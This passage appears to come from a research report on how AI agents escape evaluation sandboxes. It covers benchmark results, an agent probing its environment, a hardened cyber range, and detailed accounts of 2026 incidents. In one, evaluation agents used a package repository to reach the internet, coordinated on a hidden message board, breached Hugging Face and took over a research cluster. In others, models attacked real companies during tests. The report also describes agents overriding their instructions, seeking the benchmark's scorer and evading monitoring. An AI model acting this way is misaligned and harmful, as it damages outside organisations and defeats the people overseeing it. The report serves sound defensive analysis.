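| 5 | 3 | Known flaws in the kernel or the container engine CRI-O | 1 to 2 hours | 0 of 15 |

GPT-5 also succeeded in 40% of its runs at level 3 and in none at higher levels. Many runs cost about $1. The weaknesses at levels 1 and 2 are almost all unsafe settings rather than coding errors. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that such settings can easily arise in improvised test harnesses and fast-moving prototypes.

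The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is less firm than the results suggest. Two more experts rated the same tasks, and each gave the same rating as the first expert on only 10 or 11 of the 18. The three experts put Dirty Pipe at levels 3, 4 and 5. The finding of "nothing above level 3" therefore depends partly on which expert's ratings one uses.

### What the success rates measure

In Marchand and colleagues' tests, 49% of Opus 4.5's 90 runs ended in an escape. They also give an overall figure of 56%, which they describe as a share of runs, but it is probably the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, because 10 of 18 tasks is 55.6%. They compare the 56% with a later model's share of tasks solved at least once.

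If this reading is right, Opus 4.5 solved all six tasks at levels 1 and 2 and four of the seven at level 3. An equal 40% chance on every level 3 task would have produced a different pattern:

Chance of at least one success in five runs = 1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 92%

Opus 4.5's 14 escapes came from four of the seven tasks, on which it succeeded 70% of the time, and it never solved the other three. If each attempt at every task had had the same 40% chance of success, it would probably have solved six or seven tasks. The 40% rate is therefore not a good estimate of the chance that any particular flaw of this kind will let an agent out. Retrying would have helped a lot with some of these flaws and perhaps not at all with others.

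A model can also score low because it is unwilling to try. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failed runs, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, and in almost half of all its runs it produced refusals, often asking for authorisation first. Opus 4.5 kept trying until its budget ran out. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5.2's score would be counting on the model to keep refusing, which a different prompt or later training might change.

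In another experiment, the agents received a hint that named the weakness. Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, so much of its earlier difficulty had been in finding the weakness. GPT-5 worked faster at first but ended with about the same success rate as without the hint. A published security advisory gives attackers similar information, which is one more reason to repair a flaw soon after its disclosure.

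### Later models and crashed sandboxes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after Opus 4.5 came out. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five runs. The comparison favours it because it had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as Opus 4.5. In the original tests, each tenfold increase in the token budget had raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

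The larger budget does not explain the whole jump, because other new models did worse with the same budget. Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed 31 and GPT-5.5 failed 32.

In many of the failed runs, the agent ran a destructive exploit that broke its own sandbox, after which the agent could not issue more commands.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs with a broken sandbox |
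|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Marchand and colleagues had not seen these crashes in the original tests, perhaps because weaker models with smaller budgets rarely reached the complicated exploits that cause them. The crashes typically came about a tenth of the way through a run, and the agents then used the rest of their budget to no effect. Success on the harder tasks levelled off as budgets grew, but the many crashes make it hard to know whether the models had reached the limit of their ability.

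The benchmark counts a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, a crash would attract attention and end the agent's access. This assumes that someone investigates the crash, but a team that restarts broken sandboxes automatically could mistake an attempted escape for an ordinary fault.

A failed escape can also do damage. In the later models' failed runs, 18 crashes made the whole virtual machine unresponsive, typically after an attack on the kernel. An agent that crashed the kernel of a machine hosting many ordinary containers would stop every other sandbox on it, including those of unrelated evaluations.

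### Weaknesses that nobody planted

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had reached the secret text in four unintended ways. Two used default login credentials in the software that ran the virtual machines. The other two used known kernel flaws other than the ones planted for the task. In one of these cases, Opus 4.5 chose an older flaw even though a ready-made exploit for the intended one was available.

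The researchers closed all four routes by changing the login settings, removing an unneeded kernel feature and withdrawing a privilege. They also read the transcripts of successful runs to look for other routes.

The 18 tasks, with their planted weaknesses, measure how well models use a flaw that is certain to exist. The four unplanned cases, though few, show that specialists who were building an environment specifically to contain escaping agents still left default credentials in it. Most evaluators have less expertise in this area, and their agents do not usually report which route they took.

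The kernel cases are weaker evidence about ordinary practice because the researchers had installed very old kernels to reproduce particular flaws, and old kernels have other flaws too. An evaluator with an updated kernel would not have had either flaw.

### What an agent can learn without escaping

An agent can also gather information about its surroundings without leaving the sandbox. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how the institute placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. It asked the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, the agent's only external network access was through internal proxies that connected it to language models.

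OpenClaw identified:

- UK AISI by name
- the full name of an employee who was operating it
- the cloud provider and the hardware in use
- how the platform routed and authenticated requests to language models
- a timeline of the institute's research, which it worked out from the names of more than a thousand customised models

The institute tried to hide more after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means. Removing every detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment can also make an agent suspect a test.

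This demonstration used a single agent that was instructed to investigate, so it does not establish how often agents do this unprompted. The agent read information that the sandbox and its supporting services made available, so it didn't need to break through the sandbox's isolation. No software update would have prevented it from reading that information.

An agent that knows the layout of the infrastructure has a better idea of what it could attack, and it may pass on names and other details when it contacts outside services. An agent that realises it is being tested may also behave differently. It could deliberately perform badly (sandbagging), which would lead the evaluator to underestimate its abilities.

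Some of the exposure came from running OpenClaw inside the sandbox, where it needed a connection to a language model. Two of its five discoveries concerned that connection, which Inspect's usual design avoids. The organisation's name and the cloud provider would be harder to hide this way because they came from other parts of the environment.

### An attack on a whole network

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where people or models can practise attacks. Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges and the tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, it has no planted way in. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a route on their own.

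The institute spent five months on the range, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the range's protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines against attack. The models started with a computer on the network and no login credentials. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division.

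UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

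The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above about 78%. If the rate were lower, the chance of twelve straight successes would be below 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). This estimate does not apply to other networks, because all the runs took place on this one.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- UK AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking.
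- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- An error in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.
- Some Windows security features were off because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

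The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models had no internet access. UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models could do better with better tools, a larger budget or human guidance. In the next version, it plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

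The configuration error makes the result less informative about criminals on the internet, who would first have to get past the outer machines. It matters much less for evaluators, because an agent under test already starts inside. The agent would still begin with less access than these models had if its sandbox tightly limited the network, but its access would be closer to theirs on a cluster that lets every pod contact every other.

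Disabled safeguards are also not very unusual, because evaluators often turn them off, as UK AISI did here, to measure what a model can do without them. The lack of active defenders is a more important limit, because an evaluator who watches the agent's commands as they run might notice an attack that takes 15 hours.

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million available per run in the later SandboxEscapeBench tests. An outside attacker has to decide whether a target is worth $168, but in an evaluation with budgets of this size, the evaluator has already paid for the agent's attempt.

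Zero Energy's targets ran Windows, while evaluators build most of their infrastructure on Linux containers. The result shows that the models can find a path through a defended network on their own, but it does not measure their skill against Kubernetes or a package server.

### From ability to risk

For known weaknesses, the chance that an agent escapes from a sandbox has two parts:

Chance of escape = chance that the sandbox has a weakness × chance that the agent exploits it

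SandboxEscapeBench measures how often models exploit a weakness in sandboxes that all have one. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an organisation's sandboxes had a weakness like those at level 3. A model that exploited such weaknesses 40% of the time would escape from 2% of the sandboxes, and a model that always succeeded would escape from 5%.

By April 2026, Mythos Preview could exploit known weaknesses almost every time. As models approach that level, the risk from these weaknesses depends almost entirely on how many evaluators' sandboxes have one. No public test measures this, and another benchmark with planted flaws would not either. Evaluators could get closer to an answer by putting an exact copy of their own environment, with no planted flaws, inside a virtual machine and running an agent in it.

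The two parts are harder to separate for unknown flaws. A stronger model may find weaknesses that nobody else has noticed, so the same sandbox becomes less secure as models improve. Marchand and colleagues deliberately excluded unknown flaws so that they could compare models over time on a fixed set of known ones. According to UK AISI, every escape in the original tests used an already disclosed flaw. Exploits for these flaws were public, some of them for years, so the models may have succeeded partly by recalling them. Zero Energy is better evidence that models can discover flaws, although it covers only one network.

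The agents in all three experiments had instructions to attack or investigate, so the results show what models can do when asked. They don't show how often models attack while doing some other task, which can only be measured in evaluations where nobody asked for an attack.

### The missing tests of package services

SandboxEscapeBench leaves out application software, which includes package repositories. Marchand and colleagues explain that flaws in such software depend on which programs an organisation has installed, not on how well a container isolates an agent. The exclusion is sensible for a test of containers, but an agent in a well-configured sandbox may have a much better chance against the repository than against the container, because the repository accepts the agent's requests and can reach the internet. A sandbox that blocked escape in all 18 of the benchmark's tasks would still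 leave that route open.

Marchand and colleagues cite two other benchmarks that cover application software more generally. CVE-Bench tests agents on real flaws in web applications, a class that includes the web interfaces of repository servers. Agents succeeded on 13% of the flaws with a description and 10% without one. These results date from 2025 and are probably far below what current models can achieve. CyberGym covers 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. Agents reproduced about a fifth of them in a single try and also discovered 34 previously unknown flaws.

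A more recent test comes from Irregular, a company that assesses the hacking abilities of AI models. Its FrontierCyber suite asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are only a rough guide. GPT-6 Astra at least doubled its predecessor's success rate at every level except the highest, where neither model solved any challenges.

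FrontierCyber is closer than SandboxEscapeBench to a real attack on a repository server, because nobody planted the flaws. But its result is an average over many products, and a success rate for other software cannot predict how quickly an agent would have found the dozens of undiscovered flaws that Artifactory had in early 2026. The most detailed public evidence on that question comes from OpenAI, whose agents attacked the company's package repository during an evaluation meant to test something else.

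## The OpenAI evaluation incident of May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment got out to the internet through the company's package repository. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nobody had told them to attack either company. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

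OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated". The exception to this isolation was the internal Artifactory server, which agents were permitted to access. OpenAI describes the agents' shared credentials for the server as reader credentials, but agents could also use them to store files.

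### Notes in the package repository

The incident began with broken training tasks rather than hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to use server-side request forgery to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in the repository.

On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. They were now using the repository as a message board, and OpenAI found that they had done this without exploiting any vulnerability.

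On 26 May, agents gained indirect access to the internet through server-side request forgery, partly by using information from the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated run reached Hugging Face through a web cache that OpenAI provided for browsing, using six access tokens they had found exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July intrusion.

OpenAI described these events at the Black Hat security conference in August. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company started training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June. The model had access to Artifactory and could read what earlier models had left there. OpenAI never planned to release this model, which later drove most of the attack.

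On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test used a forged token to turn the shared credentials into an administrator's. The agents then installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. Their activity eventually overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on 4 July.

The outage prompted a fuller investigation, in which responders found an unauthorised user, unfamiliar repositories and the plugins. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a fresh copy, which also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its hacking evaluations the next day.

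### From the rebuilt server to Hugging Face

The rebuilt server went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, investigated the incident with two METR staff members. The earliest runs in their records began at around 21:00 on 7 July, about three hours before the agents got out, so the agents needed much less than 47 hours.

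Later on 8 July, agents created a new message board by writing their messages in folder names, since Artifactory let them create folders without logging in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the experimental model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it reached the internet through Artifactory instead. Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the public internet, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

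On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The credentials allowed uploads. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers read data files, and a server returned some of its own files, including credentials. The agents used a second flaw to run code on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one container to administrator-level or host access in several clusters.

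Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days.

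About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started for the evaluation joined the attack. Participation was much higher among agents that used the message board, where more than 90% of the 533 agents active while the attack was spreading took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some declined, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

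### Control of a research cluster

On 13 July, Hugging Face shut the agents out. The same day, agents at OpenAI exploited an unsafe deserialization flaw in Artifactory and stole the key the server used to sign credentials, which let them make themselves administrators at any time.

The final stage came on 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 15:59, they gained root access to a machine that hosted Artifactory by exploiting a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

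By then, agents had administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster that supported OpenAI's research sandboxes. OpenAI had given some of the cluster's service accounts, which programs use to identify themselves, more permissions than they needed. In a separate run, agents using another unreleased model found signing material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, where anyone could read it. They used it to become administrators too.

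On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### What each link changed

The table assigns each link in the chain to one of four classes: a zero-day, a known flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched, a permission broader than the work required, or an exposed credential.

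| Date in 2026 | Link | Class | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents leave notes in Artifactory | Over-broad permission | Separate runs can communicate |
| 26 May | Artifactory sends requests for agents | Probably a zero-day | Agents have indirect internet access |
| 26 June | Artifactory accepts a forged token | Zero-day | Agents control Artifactory |
| 8 July | The rebuilt Artifactory sends requests for agents | Zero-day | Agents have internet access again |
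| 8 July | Agents create folders without logging in | Over-broad permission | Runs can communicate again |
| 9 July | Agents gain root on virtual machines | Not stated | Agents control the machines but still lack direct internet access |
| 9 July | Agents take over a Modal customer's application | Over-broad permission | Agents have a base outside OpenAI |
| 10 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials | Exposed credential | Agents can upload to Hugging Face |
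| 11 July | Hugging Face's servers mishandle uploaded datasets | Two zero-days | Agents read credentials, then run code |
| 11–12 July | Agents find further credentials on those servers | Exposed credential | Agents gain administrator-level access to clusters |
| 13 July | Artifactory processes a harmful package | Zero-day | Agents obtain the signing key |
| 19 July | Agents exploit a published kernel flaw | Known unpatched flaw | Agents gain root on a host machine |
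| 19 July | Agents find leftover signing material | Exposed credential | A different model gains administrator rights |
| 19 July | Service accounts have excessive permissions | Over-broad permission | Agents control a research cluster |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, OpenAI says the Modal customer's application did not require a login, while Willison mentions a weak access key. OpenAI also does not explicitly call the flaw of 26 May a zero-day, though it describes zero-days in Artifactory as the agents' main way out to the internet.

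The table leaves out actions that had no known effect. In the most serious of these, agents exploited CVE-2026-66384 to poison Artifactory's container image cache, replacing a trusted image with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any run had used the replacement.

Only one of the 14 links is a known flaw, so installing every available update would have left almost the whole chain intact, including every step of the attack on Hugging Face. Updates might not have protected OpenAI's secrets either, because according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read them more than an hour before using the kernel flaw to gain root. The agents must have reached the secrets another way, or have taken over an earlier machine that is not in the timeline.

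Seven of the links are permissions or credentials, which evaluators can often fix on their own. The agents depended on these at several key steps. For instance, they needed upload rights before they could use the zero-days in Hugging Face's servers.

### ExploitGym's part

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw. It must turn that input into a working attack that retrieves a piece of protected text, called a flag.

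The benchmark is difficult. In the original tests, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks with two hours for each. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The remaining 7% came from the other 700 tasks, so the relative chance that agents discussed an unsolved task was:

Relative chance = (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

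An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Being stuck may not explain the whole difference, since agents with hard tasks also run longer and have more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with how much an agent reasoned, and some of these agents had reasoning budgets far beyond those of its public products.

Some tasks were probably impossible. Greenblatt cites an estimate that agents cannot exploit 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs through the intended flaw. That would be 269 to 359 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models never solved. Both figures can be correct if agents sometimes retrieved the flag through a different flaw.

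Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. OpenAI initially said the agents wanted the test solutions, and Hugging Face concluded the same. Greenblatt found that they were more interested in how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so searching for one would have made little sense. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held material about their test.

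ExploitGym cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents had already misused Artifactory while working on a spreadsheet. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to the experimental model's training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no way to do so. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, used them to change the time, and received a reward.

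The model probed its surroundings this way increasingly often over one training run. It had also trained while agents were using the first message board. OpenAI could erase the messages when it rebuilt Artifactory, but the model may have kept the habit of looking for a message board.

### Why OpenAI noticed so late

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The company had several earlier chances.

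In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. This information did not reach the leaders who later handled the outage. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

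The investigation of 5 July uncovered the administrator access, but the leaders did not recognise the importance of the board. They repaired the server and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

These signs were probably harder to interpret because the test was a hacking evaluation. A program that scans the network and looks for flaws is an obvious cause for alarm at most companies, but in a hacking evaluation it may just be doing its task, so responders have to work out whether it is attacking the right target.

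A chain-of-thought monitor is a program that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or other unwanted behaviour. OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. A monitor without those improvements might have missed some of the activity. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

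Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort through security data. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines.

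OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) considers this delay one of the main findings because a similar attack on a bank or hospital could do far more harm in a week.

### A warning shot or an isolation failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it shows that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also attributes the incident to models that resorted to misaligned strategies when their tasks were hard.

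In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) points out that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach one shared service with internet access, which Horatau considers a familiar design mistake. Browser designers assume that someone will eventually break their sandbox, so they add further barriers. Horatau argues that OpenAI put a model trained to find flaws into an environment without such precautions, then mistook the result for a discovery about AI.

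The table supports Horatau's account of how the agents got out of OpenAI. Eight of the 14 links ran through Artifactory or a machine that hosted it, and the first link required no hacking skill. The events of 9 July are especially good evidence because the network controls still worked after an agent had taken over the virtual machine beneath its sandbox. The agent reached the internet only because Artifactory offered a way around those controls. Without Artifactory, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened when it did, although the agents might have found another route with more time.

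His explanation accounts less well for what the agents did with their access. Five of the links depended on zero-days in two companies' software. Less capable agents in the same environment could have left notes for one another, but they would have had trouble getting any further. Hugging Face's weaknesses also had nothing to do with OpenAI's design. Hugging Face processes files from strangers every day and had good reason to expect hostile ones, but the agents were running code on its servers about 30 hours after they found the users' credentials.

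Shared package repositories are also common, and using one was reasonable while the programs with access to it could not find new flaws in it. Horatau is right that the weakness was in the design, but the agents' abilities made that design so dangerous. OpenAI's reading is therefore more useful to evaluators who still use such a service and have never had an incident.

Other specialists take positions between the two. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape "a classic containment failure" and the techniques mundane, but considers the agents' autonomy new. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist is not surprised that attackers can combine several flaws, but is much more surprised that agents are already so good at it.

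Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, makes nearly the opposite criticism to Horatau's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI itself treats the problem as too ordinary, and complains that its technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning. The company's shorter public summary quotes some of it. In one case, an agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face went beyond its instructions, then continued after another agent on the board told it to go ahead. Better isolation would have kept the two agents from communicating, but it would not have improved the first agent's judgment about whose instructions to follow.

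### Gaps in the public record

The incident involved one organisation and mainly one model, which OpenAI never released. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that its production safeguards made attacks on infrastructure far less common. The incident therefore does not show how often agents attack the systems around them in ordinary evaluations or released products.

OpenAI also wrote most of the public record. In July, the SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it, since describing a model as dangerously capable can also promote it. Hugging Face has since corroborated much of the attack on its own systems. Its first disclosure is particularly good evidence because Hugging Face published it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

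Events inside OpenAI have had less outside scrutiny. Greenblatt and the METR staff members worked at the company for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact any non-public information. The investigators state that the redactions did not affect their conclusions, except where noted. Their work concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened in May and on 19 July.

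The investigators' counts are also uncertain. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board. Deciding which of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack required more interpretation.

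Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Greenblatt reports that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended flaw in its target program. Without the full text, outsiders cannot judge whether another part encouraged the agents to look beyond that flaw.

Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped onto other people's computers. State officials have started to investigate. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported another from California's attorney general in October. These inquiries could produce the first account of events inside OpenAI that the company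 did not write and had no right to redact.

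## Other incidents in AI evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records. Within twelve weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and UK AISI had reported further cases in which agents under test acted against real systems. Most of these agents did not need a zero-day, because someone had left an internet connection open, by mistake or on purpose. A case from 2024 also involved a wrong setting.

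### An exposed Docker interface in 2024

OpenAI described the 2024 case in the system card for its o1 model, a safety report published with the model that September. The model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which it had to find a protected piece of text. It was supposed to break into a program in another container, but a bug in the evaluation infrastructure had kept that container from starting.

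While searching the network for its missing target, o1 found it could send requests to the Docker daemon on the machine that hosted the test. It used the daemon to start a new copy of the challenge in a way that revealed the flag. OpenAI attributed the exposed daemon to a misconfiguration and reported no harm. It did not explain how its staff had noticed the incident.

Docker's documentation warns against exposing the daemon this way. Control of the daemon amounts to control of the host, so o1 had gained far more power than it used. The host was a virtual machine, which left another barrier between the model and OpenAI's other systems. Closing the interface to containers would have helped, unlike any software update.

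### Open connections in Irregular's environments

Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber tests, also builds and runs test environments for AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had models tested in environments they believed had no internet access, but the agents could reach the internet.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. In each incident, Claude had to capture a flag on a fictional network and was told it had no internet access. It did have access, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

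- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
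- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The first three incidents Anthropic reported involved basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, so someone checking only the sandbox's direct connection might have missed the open route.

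Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified three of the incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests or monitoring the logs during them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the environment's configuration.

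The false statement about internet access may have made it harder for the models to recognise real targets. But when Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model usually acknowledged that it might be and carried on much as before. When told explicitly that it was contacting a live public server, the model did not upload the package by its original route. Anthropic has since withdrawn its July judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment.

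Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. The model exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was continuing.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular left internet access open during a capture-the-flag test, and the model exploited a flaw to breach an unnamed organisation. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta did not name the model, which The Information identified as Muse Spark 1.1.

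Less is known about the harm in Meta's case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems, but an AI model wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence. It is also unclear how Meta learned of the breach. Irregular may have alerted Meta, as it did OpenAI.

### One error or several incidents

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the public disclosures stem from one issue in "a single evaluation scenario" and are not materially separate incidents. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. The agents' instructions included the target's internal addresses, and most agents stayed inside the simulation, but a few targeted the real domain.

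This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The matching name explains why Opus 4.7 attacked that particular company, but not the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The open internet connection is a more plausible common cause of all the cases.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Whether to count them together depends on the purpose of the count. An engineer deciding what to repair can reasonably treat one faulty setting as one problem, but someone estimating the harm has to count each organisation that an agent broke into, even if the break-ins had the same cause.

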